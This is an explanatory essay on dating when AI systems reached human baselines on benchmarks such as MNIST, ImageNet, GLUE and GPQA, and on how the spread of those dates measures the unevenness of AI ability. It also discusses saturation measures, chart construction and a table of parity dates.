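# The dates at which AI reached human level on benchmarks, and what their spread says about uneven ability

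## What does it mean to measure AI's unevenness by dates?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do some kinds of work better than people and other kinds worse. The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in 1988, noting that high-level reasoning took relatively little computation and low-level perception took a great deal. Many researchers now call this unevenness jaggedness. One way to measure it is to take a set of tests in different domains, such as speech, images and mathematics, find the date on which AI first matched people on each test, and calculate how far apart those dates are.

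*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), a paper on how to test language software, prompted much of the interest in these dates with a chart of AI scores climbing to human level on one test after another. There is no agreed formula for measuring unevenness from such a chart. The result depends on which tests one includes, whose scores one counts as human, and how one treats tests where AI still trails. A reader who understands these choices should be able to judge two separate claims: that AI now reaches human level in different domains at closer intervals than it once did, and that AI has become less uneven as a result.

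### Benchmarks, baselines and crossings

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. In MNIST, a simple benchmark, the items are pictures of handwritten digits, and the score is the share that a program labels correctly. Yvette Graham, in an OECD chapter on language technology, writes that the usual purpose is to compare methods on the same task and find out which is most promising.

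Benchmarks are often labelled with the names of broader abilities. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* lists MNIST under "handwriting recognition" and GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, under "math problem-solving". The essay *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* warns against taking such labels literally, because a system can beat people on a test without beating them at the ability in the label. Kiela and colleagues noted the same problem with language benchmarks, where models that scored better than humans still failed on simple examples from outside the test.

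The frontier score on a benchmark is the best published score by any AI system up to a given date. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) computes it as a running maximum over all models, so it never falls. If one model scores 60% in January and a rival scores 55% in March, the frontier score in March is still 60%. Different models can set the frontier score on different benchmarks.

The human baseline is the score of a stated group of people on the benchmark used to test the AI. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions from late 2023, has a well-documented baseline. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives experts' score as 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes the experts themselves recognised. The best model when GPQA was released scored 39%.

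The parity date is when the frontier score first equals or passes the human baseline, and the time to parity runs from the benchmark's release to that date. On GPQA the time to parity was roughly a year. By December 2024, when OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.7%, AI had passed both versions of the expert baseline. The choice of baseline can matter more on other benchmarks, such as ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) reports that AI took three years to go from the level of an untrained person to that of a trained one.

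Writers often confuse human parity with saturation, the state in which a benchmark no longer separates the best systems. In Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI*, a 2023 update of the Dynabench chart, "saturating" means passing human performance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* defines saturation as scores above 90%. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful definition, which doesn't depend on human performance. It divides the gap between the best and fifth-best scores on a benchmark by the standard error of that gap (the size of difference that chance alone would often produce). It then converts the result, R, into an index, exp(−R²), which approaches 1 as the top systems become indistinguishable.

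Suppose a test has 1,000 items, the best system scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 94%. With the paper's default settings, the index is about 0.97, which is in the highest band. If people score 98% on that test, it saturated before AI reached human level, but if they score 80%, AI reached human level first, perhaps years earlier.

Jaggedness also has to be measured against people. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper, that people are uneven as well, so a model with the same strengths and weaknesses as people would count as smooth. Their example is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 2025 AIME, a 15-question mathematics exam, it scored 13.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the human entrants' average of 6.24 (standard deviation 3.5). On the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 it scored 41%,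 which is 1.02 standard deviations below the human average of 64.2%. These figures describe one model at one moment, while parity dates describe the history of a whole field.

### The date of parity and the time to parity

The most commonly quoted numbers are times to parity, the years from a benchmark's release until AI reaches human level on it, and they are easily mistaken for dates. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) gives about 18 years for MNIST, about six for ImageNet and about one for GLUE, a set of exercises in understanding English. The benchmarks were released in 1998, 2009 and 2018, so AI reached parity in about 2016, 2015 and 2019. The durations span 17 years, but the parity dates span only four. AI took three times as long to reach parity on MNIST as on ImageNet, but did so at nearly the same time because MNIST was released eleven years earlier.

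Parity dates can also be far apart when the time to parity is always the same. Suppose three benchmarks appear in 2010, 2014 and 2022, and AI matches people on each one two years after its release. The times to parity have no spread, but the parity dates are 2012, 2016 and 2024, a spread of 12 years.

The early charts most clearly showed a fall in the time to parity, but this does not establish that AI is reaching human level in different domains at closer dates. Both the time to parity and the spread of crossing dates also depend on when benchmarks were released, since no one can record a crossing on a test that does not yet exist.

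### Why count in years

Scores on different tests have no common unit. A gain of ten percentage points on a science quiz is a different amount of progress from the same gain on a set of household chores for robots, and Margondai and colleagues warn that the scores in their own chart can be compared only within a benchmark. Dates provide a common unit because a year is the same length in every domain.

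Dates also have the advantage of not depending on how scores are scaled. To find a parity date, an analyst needs to know only whether the frontier score is above or below the human baseline, so any rescaling that preserves the order of scores leaves the date unchanged. For example, plotting the logarithm of a score instead of the score itself produces a very different curve, but the curve still crosses the human baseline on the same date. However, a parity date doesn't show how far AI trailed beforehand or how far ahead it went afterwards.

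Economic statisticians had a version of this idea well before AI researchers did. Sicherl (1999), in *A New Perspective in Comparative Analysis of Information Society Indicators*, defined the time distance between two series as the difference between the times at which they reach the same level X: S = tᵢ(X) − tⱼ(X). For 1997 he put Italy 18.3 years ahead of Slovenia in income per head, and Slovenia 1.6 years ahead of Italy in internet hosts per head. Income and internet hosts are measured in different units, but the two gaps can be compared because both are in years. In a later OECD working paper, *New Understanding and Insights from Time-Series Data Based on Two Generic Measures* (2011), Sicherl presented the method as a complement to ordinary comparisons, not a replacement.

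Measuring by dates has to complement measuring by level, because a gap in years and a gap in level can move in opposite directions. In Sicherl's data, Finland had 8.8 times as many internet hosts per head as Slovenia at the end of 1996 and 8.0 times as many in August 1999. But over the same period, Slovenia's lag behind Finland grew from just under three years to nearly five, because Slovenia's own growth had slowed.

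METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) contains a similar calculation for AI. METR, which evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the time a human professional would need for tasks the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were about fifty times shorter than those for mathematics, science questions and software. Both were doubling at similar rates, and METR put computer use about two years behind. A factor of fifty is about 5.6 doublings, which take a little under two years at four months each. METR says the estimate for screen-based computer use is very uncertain because it comes from a single benchmark.

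The same factor of fifty would take longer to cover in a slower field. METR gives a doubling time of about 20 months for Tesla's self-driving software, and at that pace 5.6 doublings take more than nine years. Sicherl states the general rule that, other things being equal, faster growth means a shorter time distance. Parity dates can therefore move closer together simply because progress has sped up everywhere, while the domains remain as unequal in difficulty as before.

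### Three measures of spread

An analyst could use any of at least three numbers to summarize the spread of the three invented domains, which reach human level in 2012, 2016 and 2024.

The range is the latest date minus the earliest, here 12 years. It is the easiest measure of spread to explain, but it ignores every date in between.

The interquartile range is the distance between the first and third quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the dates. With only three dates, here 2012, 2016 and 2024, the range depends on how the quartiles are calculated. One common method places them halfway between neighbouring dates, at 2014 and 2020, which gives a range of six years. Another leaves out the median before splitting the list, which puts the quartiles at 2012 and 2024 and gives a range of 12 years. The difference shrinks as the number of domains grows, but sets of parity dates are often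 small.

The standard deviation measures how far the dates typically lie from their mean. The mean here is 2017.33, and the three dates differ from it by −5.33, −1.33 and +6.67 years. The squares of those differences add up to 74.67. Dividing by three and taking the square root gives 4.99 years. Statisticians divide by two instead when they treat the data as a sample from something larger, which gives 6.11 years. Morris and colleagues divide by the full number of tasks in their index of jaggedness, which is the standard deviation of a model's scores relative to people. Doing the same for parity dates is reasonable if the chosen domains are the only ones of interest, but harder to defend if they are meant to represent human ability in general.

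The table adds a fourth domain in which AI still trails people in October 2026. Household work is one candidate, since Margondai and colleagues cite a finding in Stanford's 2026 AI Index that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Statisticians would call such a benchmark censored, because its parity date is known only to lie in the future. The table shows each measure if the fourth domain reaches parity before the end of 2026, the earliest possible case, and if it does so in 2040. It places quartiles by interpolating between neighbouring dates and divides by the full number of domains.

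| Measure, in years | Three crossed domains | Fourth crosses in 2026 | Fourth crosses in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 12 | 14 | 28 |
| Interquartile range | 6 | 9.5 | 13 |
| Standard deviation | 5.0 | 5.7 | 10.7 |

An analyst who leaves out the fourth domain will report the left-hand column, whether AI is a month or a century away from parity in that domain. The middle column gives lower bounds, so in 2026 we can say only that the range is at least 14 years. The bound rises each year that AI doesn't reach parity in the fourth domain. If it still hasn't by 2030, the range will be at least 18 years, even though the dates for the other three domains will be the same.

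With enough domains, the interquartile range is the measure least affected by missing parity dates. With nine domains and the same convention, it depends only on the third and seventh dates, so two domains without a parity date at the end of the list don't change it. With four domains, they can change it, as the table shows. Missing dates affect the range and the standard deviation however many domains there are, and if AI never matches people in some domain, neither measure has a finite value.

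### Separate systems made the early crossings

The frontier score takes the best result from any system, so the dates in a spread can come from different systems. When AI first matched people at reading digits or labelling photographs, researchers built a separate specialised program for each task, and the program that recognised digits could not transcribe a telephone call. Graham says readers have to take this kind of narrow AI into account when they interpret benchmark results in language research.

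A gap of several years between two such crossings reflects the research field's progress, which depends on the difficulty of the tasks, where researchers put their effort, and how much data they had. It doesn't measure the unevenness of any one system, because different systems made the two crossings. A small gap doesn't measure it either. A dozen unrelated programs might all match people in a single year, so that the spread of their parity dates was close to zero, even if each program was useless outside its own test.

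## How were the Dynabench charts made, and do larger surveys bear them out?

A small chart on the first page of the *Dynabench* paper made parity dates popular. In it, Kiela and colleagues plotted the best score over time on six benchmarks: MNIST, ImageNet, GLUE, Switchboard (transcribing recorded telephone conversations) and two versions of SQuAD (answering questions about a passage of text). They set the first result on each benchmark to −1 and human performance to 0, so that tests with different scoring rules could share one vertical axis.

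### What the 2021 chart was for

Kiela and colleagues used the chart to begin their case against relying on fixed tests in language research, not to measure unevenness. They argued that if systems beat people on a benchmark but still failed on simple examples, the benchmark had to be a poor substitute for the ability people cared about.

The Meta AI post that launched Dynabench in September 2020 gives examples of how a system can score well without the ability being tested. In tests that ask questions about pictures, the answer to "how many" is often 2, so a system that has learned this pattern can gain marks without counting. In tests of whether one sentence follows from another, a system can do well by reading only the second sentence.

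Their remedy was a website, also called Dynabench, where people try to write examples that fool the best current models. Other people check the examples, researchers train better models on them, and a new round begins. By the time of the paper, annotators had written about 268,000 examples for the first four tasks, and 33% to 44% of them, depending on the task, were confirmed model errors. On ANLI, the version of the sentence-judging test that annotators built this way, models that scored over 90% on the older versions scored no higher than 50% in the second and third rounds.

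This purpose affected which tests went on the chart, since someone who wants to show that tests wear out will naturally pick ones that have. The six lines omit ANLI, although Kiela and colleagues discuss it in the same paper and report that GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, did barely better than chance on it. ANLI was a censored benchmark in 2021, meaning that AI had not yet reached human level on it. A spread calculated from the six lines leaves out such tests, so it is probably too small.

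### How the scale works

Kiela and three co-authors brought the chart up to date in 2023 for Contextual AI, a company that builds language-model software for businesses. They also published the formula that places each score on the vertical axis:

position = (X − Human) / |Start − Human|

X is a system's score and Human is the human baseline. Start is the best baseline score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Researchers usually report in such papers how a few existing systems do on the new test.

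Suppose people score 90 on a test and a new system scores 85. If Start is 70, the system stands at −5/20, or −0.25. If Start is 50, it stands at −5/40, or −0.125. If AI then takes one more year to reach 90, the line rises that year by 0.25 in the first case and by 0.125 in the second. The same progress looks twice as steep if the benchmark's creators began with the stronger system.

The choice of Start does not affect the date on which the line reaches zero. The denominator is a fixed positive number for each benchmark, so the fraction is negative when X is below Human, zero when they are equal and positive when X is higher. Only a different human baseline would change that date. If the people in the example had scored 85 instead of 90, AI would have reached parity a year earlier.

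The starting score also affects how far ahead of people a system seems once it has passed them. In the example, a score of 95 appears at +0.25 with the stronger start and +0.125 with the weaker one. Two lines at the same height above zero can therefore represent different leads over people.

The formula works only where a higher score is better. Researchers usually report speech recognition as an error rate, so a starting error of 20% against a human error of 6% would come out at +1 instead of −1. An analyst has to convert the errors to accuracies (80% and 94% here) before applying the formula.

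Each line climbs one unit from its start to the human baseline at zero, so its average slope is one divided by the time it took. Meta AI gives about 18 years for MNIST, six for ImageNet and one for GLUE, which makes the average slopes about 0.06, 0.17 and 1 unit a year. A line's steepness therefore reflects how long AI took to reach human level, and the date it did so is where the line meets zero.

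The slope also depends on when the line begins, which is not always the year the benchmark was released. Switchboard came out in 1992, but the data file for a later version of the chart, Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024), has no scores from before 1998. The Switchboard line therefore starts at least six years after the benchmark's release and looks steeper than it would if it covered the whole period.

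### The 2023 update and the labels that followed

By 2023 Kiela and his co-authors considered the original plot "hopelessly outdated". They added six benchmarks for language models, which had driven most of the recent progress. In their account, AI passed people on GLUE within a year and on SuperGLUE, its harder replacement, even faster, and researchers responded by building much harder tests. AI had largely solved one of these, HellaSwag, by 2023. BIG-Bench Hard was the only benchmark on which AI still trailed people by a wide margin, relative to where it had started.

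Researchers had also changed how they tested models. Earlier systems usually trained on many examples of the benchmark's task. After GPT-3, researchers often gave a model only a handful of examples in its instructions, or none, which is harder. Kiela and his co-authors say this made the newer lines slightly less steep. The chart therefore combines results from two kinds of testing, and the change weakened the impression that AI was catching up faster.

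Many of the scores came through Papers With Code, a website that collected published benchmark results but had large gaps in its coverage. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, checked a random sample of 20 datasets, which 7,595 papers had introduced or cited. In a random sample of 365 of the citing papers, 14 reported a new record, which suggests about 291 record-setting papers overall. Papers With Code had 95 of them, roughly a third. Because the estimate depends on only 14 papers, the true share could be anywhere from about a fifth to somewhat more than half.

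A missing record can make a parity date too late. If the website omits the first system to match people on a test, the line crosses zero only at the next such system it lists. The six benchmarks of 2021 were popular, so their records were probably more complete than average. Ott and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis which found that the omitted papers were mostly little cited. But a delay of even a few months matters for a benchmark like GLUE, on which AI is supposed to have caught up in about a year.

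The chart soon appeared outside research papers. Our World in Data used the 2021 data in a history of AI to show how rapidly language and image recognition had developed. Then, in August 2023, TIME used the updated version in *4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023), which argued that growth in computing power and data, along with better algorithms, had driven AI's progress, and that most people in the field expected these trends to continue.

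In April 2024, Our World in Data published its own version of the 2023 chart. It multiplied the scale by 100, so that lines run from −100 to 0, and named each of the twelve benchmarks after an ability.

| Benchmark | What a system has to do | Our World in Data's label | First charted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Identify handwritten digits | Handwriting recognition | 2021 |
| Switchboard | Transcribe telephone conversations | Speech recognition | 2021 |
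| ImageNet | Label photographs | Image recognition | 2021 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Find answers in a passage | Reading comprehension | 2021 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | The same, but some questions have no answer | Reading comprehension with unanswerable questions | 2021 |
| GLUE | Do a set of English-language exercises | Language understanding | 2021 |
| SuperGLUE | Do a harder set | Nuanced language interpretation | 2023 |
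| HellaSwag | Choose how a described scene continues | Predictive reasoning | 2023 |
| MMLU | Answer questions across many subjects | General knowledge tests | 2023 |
| GSM8K | Solve school-level word problems | Math problem-solving | 2023 |
| HumanEval | Write short programs | Code generation | 2023 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Do tasks on which models had trailed people | Complex reasoning | 2023 |

The staff assigned the labels after reviewing what each benchmark mainly tests. The twelve tests are far from independent, though the labels make them look like twelve separate human abilities. SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0 are two editions of one test, and SuperGLUE is the successor to GLUE. Nine of the tests use written language or code, and only three use digits, photographs or speech, so a spread calculated over all twelve would mostly compare language tests with each other. Counting the two SQuADs as one domain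 and the two GLUEs as another would give ten domains and a different spread.

Our World in Data's version also gives only the year of each score, so a reader can tell when AI reached human level only to within a year or so. That is good enough for MNIST but very coarse for SuperGLUE. The data stop in 2023, so a benchmark on which AI trailed people then, such as BIG-Bench Hard, still appears that way to a reader in 2026.

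### The claim that AI was catching up faster

Kiela and colleagues wrote in 2021 that machine learning once needed decades to pass human performance on a benchmark and now routinely needed only a few years. Meta AI had made much the same claim in its 2020 post, with figures for MNIST, ImageNet and GLUE. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022), which describes a tool for adding tasks to Dynabench, repeats the claim, saying that MNIST, Switchboard and ImageNet took "several years" to saturate, while SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE took about a year.

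These statements come from overlapping teams and concern the same few benchmarks, so they amount to one piece of evidence. They are also imprecise, since the 18 years for MNIST are described as "decades" in one version and "several years" in another. The post gives no scores, human baselines or dates to support its figures, and it describes researchers as achieving human-level performance on MNIST but surpassing people on ImageNet. Matching people and beating them could be years apart where progress near the human level is slow, as it often is on a test that people do almost perfectly.

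A handful of benchmarks chosen because AI had caught up with humans on them can't establish a general trend. Three larger surveys since then support the milder claim that many benchmarks stop being informative within a few years. They don't measure the time to human parity, because none compares scores with a human baseline.

### Three definitions of a worn-out benchmark

Ott and colleagues ran the largest survey. From a July 2022 export of Papers With Code, they covered 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, across 947 tasks. About half of the benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates. To compare the histories of scores, they kept only those with at least five record results over at least a year, which left 1,079 histories from 654 benchmarks. (A benchmark can have several histories because researchers may score it in several ways.)

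They then used a self-organising map, a type of neural network that groups similar curves, to sort the histories by shape. In 460 of them, the record grew fairly steadily. In 378, it came close to its final level early and then hardly moved. In the other 241, it stayed flat for a long time and then jumped.

To compare gains across tests, Ott and colleagues measured each new record as a share of all the progress so far: r = (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) / (M − A), where Rᵢ is the new record, Rᵢ₋₁ the one before, A the first result and M the latest. If the records on a test are 50, 60, 70 and 75, the three gains are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The formula uses the best score so far where Contextual AI's uses the human baseline. The gains on every test therefore add up to 1, whether AI has risen from 20% to 40% while people score 95% or overtook people years ago. Ott and colleagues would have preferred a fixed ceiling,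 such as the score of human experts, but no one had collected those scores for the vast majority of their benchmarks.

Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, used a much simpler rule, counting a benchmark as saturated once any model reached 80% accuracy on it. They applied this rule to the scores that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published for their own models up to August 2025, on 52 benchmarks. Models had saturated 27 of these, mostly tests of common sense and logic, mathematics, general knowledge or reading. They had saturated few of the tests of programming, or of skills particular to language models such as using software tools.

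The 80% saturation line has no fixed relation to human ability. A model that scored 76% on GPQA would have passed both versions of the expert baseline (65% and 74%) without saturating the benchmark. On a test where people score 95%, a model that scores 80% has saturated the benchmark but makes four times as many errors as people do.

Akhtar and colleagues used neither kind of threshold. Their index, described earlier, rises towards 1 as the best and fifth-best models become indistinguishable. They left out human baselines because these are often missing or inconsistent, and because a benchmark can still separate models long after AI has passed people. Of the 60 text-only benchmarks they examined, 29 scored at least 0.7, which they call high saturation, and 14 of those scored at least 0.9.

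The count of 29 depends on how the formula treats test length. The index includes an estimate of how much scores vary by chance, which shrinks as a test gets longer. A few of the 60 benchmarks are enormous, and Akhtar and colleagues didn't want size to dominate, so by default they replace the number of items with its square root. The ordinary formula for sampling error uses the full number. Using the full number in the earlier example of a 1,000-item test with scores of 95% and 94% lowers the index from 0.97 to 0.38, which moves it from the highest band to the middle one.

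They tested this choice across all 60 benchmarks. The two versions ranked the benchmarks similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but put only 18% of them in the same band. The index is therefore fairly reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation, but much less reliable for counting how many are saturated.

### Are newer benchmarks wearing out faster?

Ott and colleagues concluded that many benchmarks quickly trend towards stagnation or saturation, especially in recent years. In language processing, researchers created new benchmarks rapidly from 2015 to 2018, and from 2019 many benchmarks had no new records. But sorting the curves by shape can't show whether saturation was getting faster, because the researchers resampled each history to a common length before comparing them. A test that levelled off after one year can therefore fall in the same group as one that took ten.

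A line can also go flat for reasons other than the test running out of room. Ott and colleagues note that the technology may have stalled or researchers may have lost interest. Lost interest is probably common, because attention was so uneven. Among language datasets that first had results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the rest combined. When nobody submits a score, the record can't rise, and the benchmark looks saturated even if humans would score far higher.

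Their group of steadily growing benchmarks suggests that a benchmark isn't necessarily saturated when AI matches people. Their example is ImageNet, on which Meta AI had counted AI as surpassing people after about six years, or around 2015. Researchers were still setting records on image classification well into 2021.

In this survey, 241 histories, more than a fifth, stayed flat and then rose suddenly, and Ott and colleagues concluded that progress on benchmarks is hard to predict. To include a benchmark where AI still trails people in a spread, an analyst has to guess its parity date, and the obvious method is to extend the recent trend. For a test in a flat stretch, that would put the date decades away or never, even though its scores might soon jump.

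Deveci and Ataman took the release dates of their 25 unsaturated benchmarks as a sign of rapid saturation. Fifteen came from 2025 and eight from 2024. The two older ones, ActivityNet and EgoSchema, both test video understanding. But a list of benchmarks that remain unsolved on one day can't show how long the solved ones took, and this pattern would appear even if saturation had not sped up. Suppose AI always took two years to reach 80% on a new benchmark, whether in 2015 or 2025. A survey in August 2025 would then find that AI had saturated everything released before August 2023 and nothing released since, which is close to what they found.

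They also wrote that AI had surpassed nearly all benchmarks released before 2025, but their own numbers do not support this. Ten benchmarks from before 2025 were still below 80%, so even if all 27 saturated benchmarks came from before 2025, AI had saturated only 27 of 37, or 73%. The claim is more accurate for benchmarks released before 2024, of which only two were still below 80%.

This sample also depends on what companies choose to report. Deveci and Ataman found that once a company's models do well on a benchmark, its later announcements tend to leave that benchmark out. After 2023, the three companies adopted many new tests of mathematics, programming and image understanding, but none of reading or common sense. Such a list therefore shifts over time towards domains where AI still has room to improve. Spreads calculated from company reports in 2020 and 2025 would cover different abilities,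 so any difference between them would partly reflect the companies' choices.

Of the three, only Akhtar and colleagues compared benchmarks by age with a single measure. They found that 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The average index rose from 0.51 for the youngest group to 0.52 for the middle group and 0.60 for the oldest. The trend is weak and fell short of the usual standard for statistical significance, but age and the number of test items were the two most consistent predictors in a model that combined many factors.

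The weak trend has at least three possible explanations. Newer benchmarks may wear out faster, since they are nearly as saturated as the old ones after far less time. Saturation by this definition can also reverse, because the index falls if one company releases a model that scores well above the rest, so older benchmarks don't necessarily stay saturated. Finally, the sample consists largely of benchmarks that developers still use. Researchers abandon many tests that no longer distinguish between models, and including those tests would have raised the figure for the older group. A single snapshot can't separate these explanations, and Akhtar and colleagues call for data that follow benchmarks continuously over time.

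### When the definitions disagree

The two invented tests below, each with 1,000 items, show how much the definitions can differ. The index uses the default settings of Akhtar and colleagues.

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 95% | 65% |
| Best model | 85% | 78% |
| Fifth-best model | 84% | 60% |
| Has AI reached human parity? | No | Yes |
| Has AI reached 80%? | Yes | No |
| Saturation index | 0.99 (very high) | 0.08 (low) |

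Test A counts as saturated under both definitions that ignore human performance, although the best model still makes three times as many errors as the human group. Test B is unsaturated under both, even though AI is well past human level on it. Counting saturated benchmarks, however large the sample, is therefore a poor way to estimate how many AI has reached human level on. The share of tests like A in a field could rise without AI getting any closer to human level on them.

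BIG-Bench Hard shows that real benchmarks can be as awkward. In Contextual AI's 2023 update, it was the only test on which AI was still clearly behind people. Two years later, Deveci and Ataman named only two benchmarks from before 2024 on which no model had reached 80%, and BIG-Bench Hard was not one of them. In 2026, Akhtar and colleagues listed it among the benchmarks that remain unsaturated after long exposure, because the leading models still get noticeably different scores on it. All three descriptions can be correct, but only the first compares AI with people, so the later surveys cannot show whether AI has since caught up.

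## When did AI reach the human baseline on each benchmark?

The table below covers 21 benchmarks: the six on the 2021 chart, the six that Contextual AI added in 2023 and nine that matter for more recent claims. It dates each crossing to the first public result that equals or beats the human baseline published by the benchmark's creators. If they published none, it uses the earliest human score another team measured on the same test. A public result can be a paper, an announcement or a leaderboard entry, even if nobody outside the developer could use the system yet.

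Many baselines are given to only one decimal place, so a score counts as equal to the baseline if the two match after rounding. Times to parity are in years. For a censored benchmark, the date column gives the last date when AI is known to have scored below the baseline. Dates are accurate to about a month, because a team's paper, press release and leaderboard entry often appear weeks apart.

A dagger marks a benchmark with no sound human baseline. Either nobody published a figure, or the figure comes from one or two people, a very small sample, a different test, or the way the designers chose the questions.

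| Benchmark | Domain | Released | Human baseline | First system at or above it | Parity date | Time to parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST † | Handwritten digits | 1998 | 0.2% error | IDSIA's committee of networks, 0.23% error | Feb 2012 | 14 |
| Switchboard | Telephone speech | 1992 | 5.9% error | Microsoft's speech recogniser, 5.9% error | Oct 2016 | 24 |
| ImageNet † | Photographs | 2009 | 5.1% error | Microsoft's PReLU network, 4.94% error | Feb 2015 | 5.7 |
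| SQuAD 1.1 | Reading | Jun 2016 | 82.3% | Microsoft, 82.7%, and Alibaba, 82.4% | Jan 2018 | 1.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | Reading | Jun 2018 | 86.8% | HIT and iFLYTEK's version of BERT, 87.1% | Mar 2019 | 0.8 |
| GLUE | English exercises | Apr 2018 | 87.1 | XLNet, 88.4 | Jun 2019 | 1.2 |
| SuperGLUE | English exercises | May 2019 | 89.8 | Microsoft's DeBERTa, 90.3 | Jan 2021 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | Everyday inference | May 2019 | 95.6% | CompassMTL, about 96% | Oct 2022 | 3.4 |
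| GSM8K † | School mathematics | Oct 2021 | 60% | Google's PaLM, 74% | Spring 2022 | 0.5 |
| MMLU | Academic knowledge | Sep 2020 | 89.8% | Google's Gemini Ultra, 90.0% | Dec 2023 | 3.3 |
| HumanEval † | Short programs | Jul 2021 | None | – | No date | – |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning | Oct 2022 | 67.7% | OpenAI's Codex, 73.9% | Oct 2022 | 0 |
| MATH † | Competition mathematics | Mar 2021 | 90% | OpenAI's o1, about 95% | Sep 2024 | 3.5 |
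| GPQA Diamond | Graduate science | Nov 2023 | 81.2% | OpenAI's o3, 87.7% | Dec 2024 | 1.1 |
| ARC-AGI-1 † | Visual puzzles | Nov 2019 | 97% and 98% | Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, 98% | Feb 2026 | 6.3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 † | Visual puzzles | Mar 2025 | 100% | None | After Nov 2026 | Over 1.7 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Unfamiliar games | Mar 2026 | Median number of moves | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Sep 2026 | 0.4 |
| OSWorld | Computer use | Apr 2024 | 72.4% | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 72.7% | Feb 2026 | 1.8 |
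| SimpleBench | Trick questions | 2024 | 83.7% | None by early 2026 | After early 2026 | Over 1 |
| ClockBench | Reading clock faces | Sep 2025 | 89.1% | None | After Sep 2026 | Over 1 |
| BEHAVIOR-1K † | Robot housework | 2022 | None | None | No date | – |

The evidence is better for SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE, whose organisers kept the test answers hidden and scored every entry themselves. The dates for MMLU, MATH, GPQA Diamond and OSWorld depend on scores that companies reported for their own models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which also charts scores against human baselines, assumes that company figures are accurate. It notes, however, that outside testers have sometimes found lower scores than developers reported, and that a model may have been trained on test questions.

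Official leaderboards have the opposite weakness, because developers don't always submit their best models. On Video-MMMU, a test of learning from educational videos, Stanford HAI concluded from the leaderboard's top score of 66% that no model had reached the human score of 74.4% as of 2025. But OpenAI had announced a score of about 85% for GPT-5 in August 2025.

### Digits, speech and photographs

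The human baseline for MNIST comes from an earlier collection of digits, on which researchers estimated in the early 1990s that people misread about 0.2%. In February 2012 Dan Cireşan, Ueli Meier and Jürgen Schmidhuber, of the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, reported an error rate of 0.23% from a committee of 35 neural networks. They called this near-human. On MNIST's 10,000 test digits, their system made 23 errors, compared with about 20 at the estimated human rate.

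A gap of three misread digits is too small to settle when AI reached parity on MNIST, because a human error estimate of "0.2%" could mean anything from 15 to 24 errors. On that reading, AI reached parity in 2012, after 14 years. If parity requires 20 errors or fewer, AI reached it later in the decade. This probably explains why MNIST has two times to parity, 14 years and the 18 that Meta AI gave, although Meta AI didn't name the system it had in mind. Meta AI's round numbers put MNIST parity a year after ImageNet parity, while the table puts it three years before.

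Researchers disagreed about when AI reached human level on the Switchboard speech recognition benchmark because they measured different human error rates. The corpus had no human score, so in October 2016 a Microsoft team sent the test recordings to a professional transcription service. The transcribers got 5.9% of words wrong, as did Microsoft's system, and the company announced human parity. In March 2017 an IBM team reported that careful transcribers whose work was given extra checks made only 5.1% errors. IBM's own system had a 5.5% error rate, so IBM concluded that nobody had reached parity yet. Microsoft reduced its system's error rate to 5.1% that August.

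The dispute therefore moves the date by ten months. The choice of starting point changes the time to parity much more. The recordings came out in 1992, but researchers mostly test on a set of calls that American government evaluators assembled in 2000, and counting from 2000 cuts the time from 24 years to 16.

AI Impacts credits ResNet, a very deep network from Microsoft, with crossing the human baseline on ImageNet in December 2015, when it got 4.49% of images wrong. An answer counts as right if the correct label is among five guesses. A Microsoft group with the same lead researcher, Kaiming He, had already reported 4.94% in February 2015, in a paper whose title claimed to surpass human-level performance. A Google team reported a slightly lower figure within days. The February date is the correct one under the rule, though both dates round to "about six years" from the 2009 release.

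The human error rate of 5.1% comes from one person, the better of two annotators who trained themselves on the categories, and is based on the 1,500 images he labelled. A sample of that size gives the estimate a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, more than three times the gap between 5.1% and 4.94%. The February result was therefore level with the annotator, and ResNet's was the first of these to beat him by a full standard error. AI Impacts also tested five untrained people, whose median accuracy was 81%, which AI had passed in 2012.

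### Reading and language tests

SQuAD 1.1 is scored by exact match, which counts answers that match a human answer word for word, and by F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. In early January 2018, Microsoft and Alibaba each submitted a system that beat the human exact-match score of 82.3% by less than half a point, and newspapers reported that machines could now read better than people. No system beat the human F1 score of 91.2% until that autumn.

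The paper that introduced SQuAD in 2016 reported a human exact-match score of 77.0%, which the organisers later replaced on the leaderboard with a higher one. AI passed the original score during 2017.

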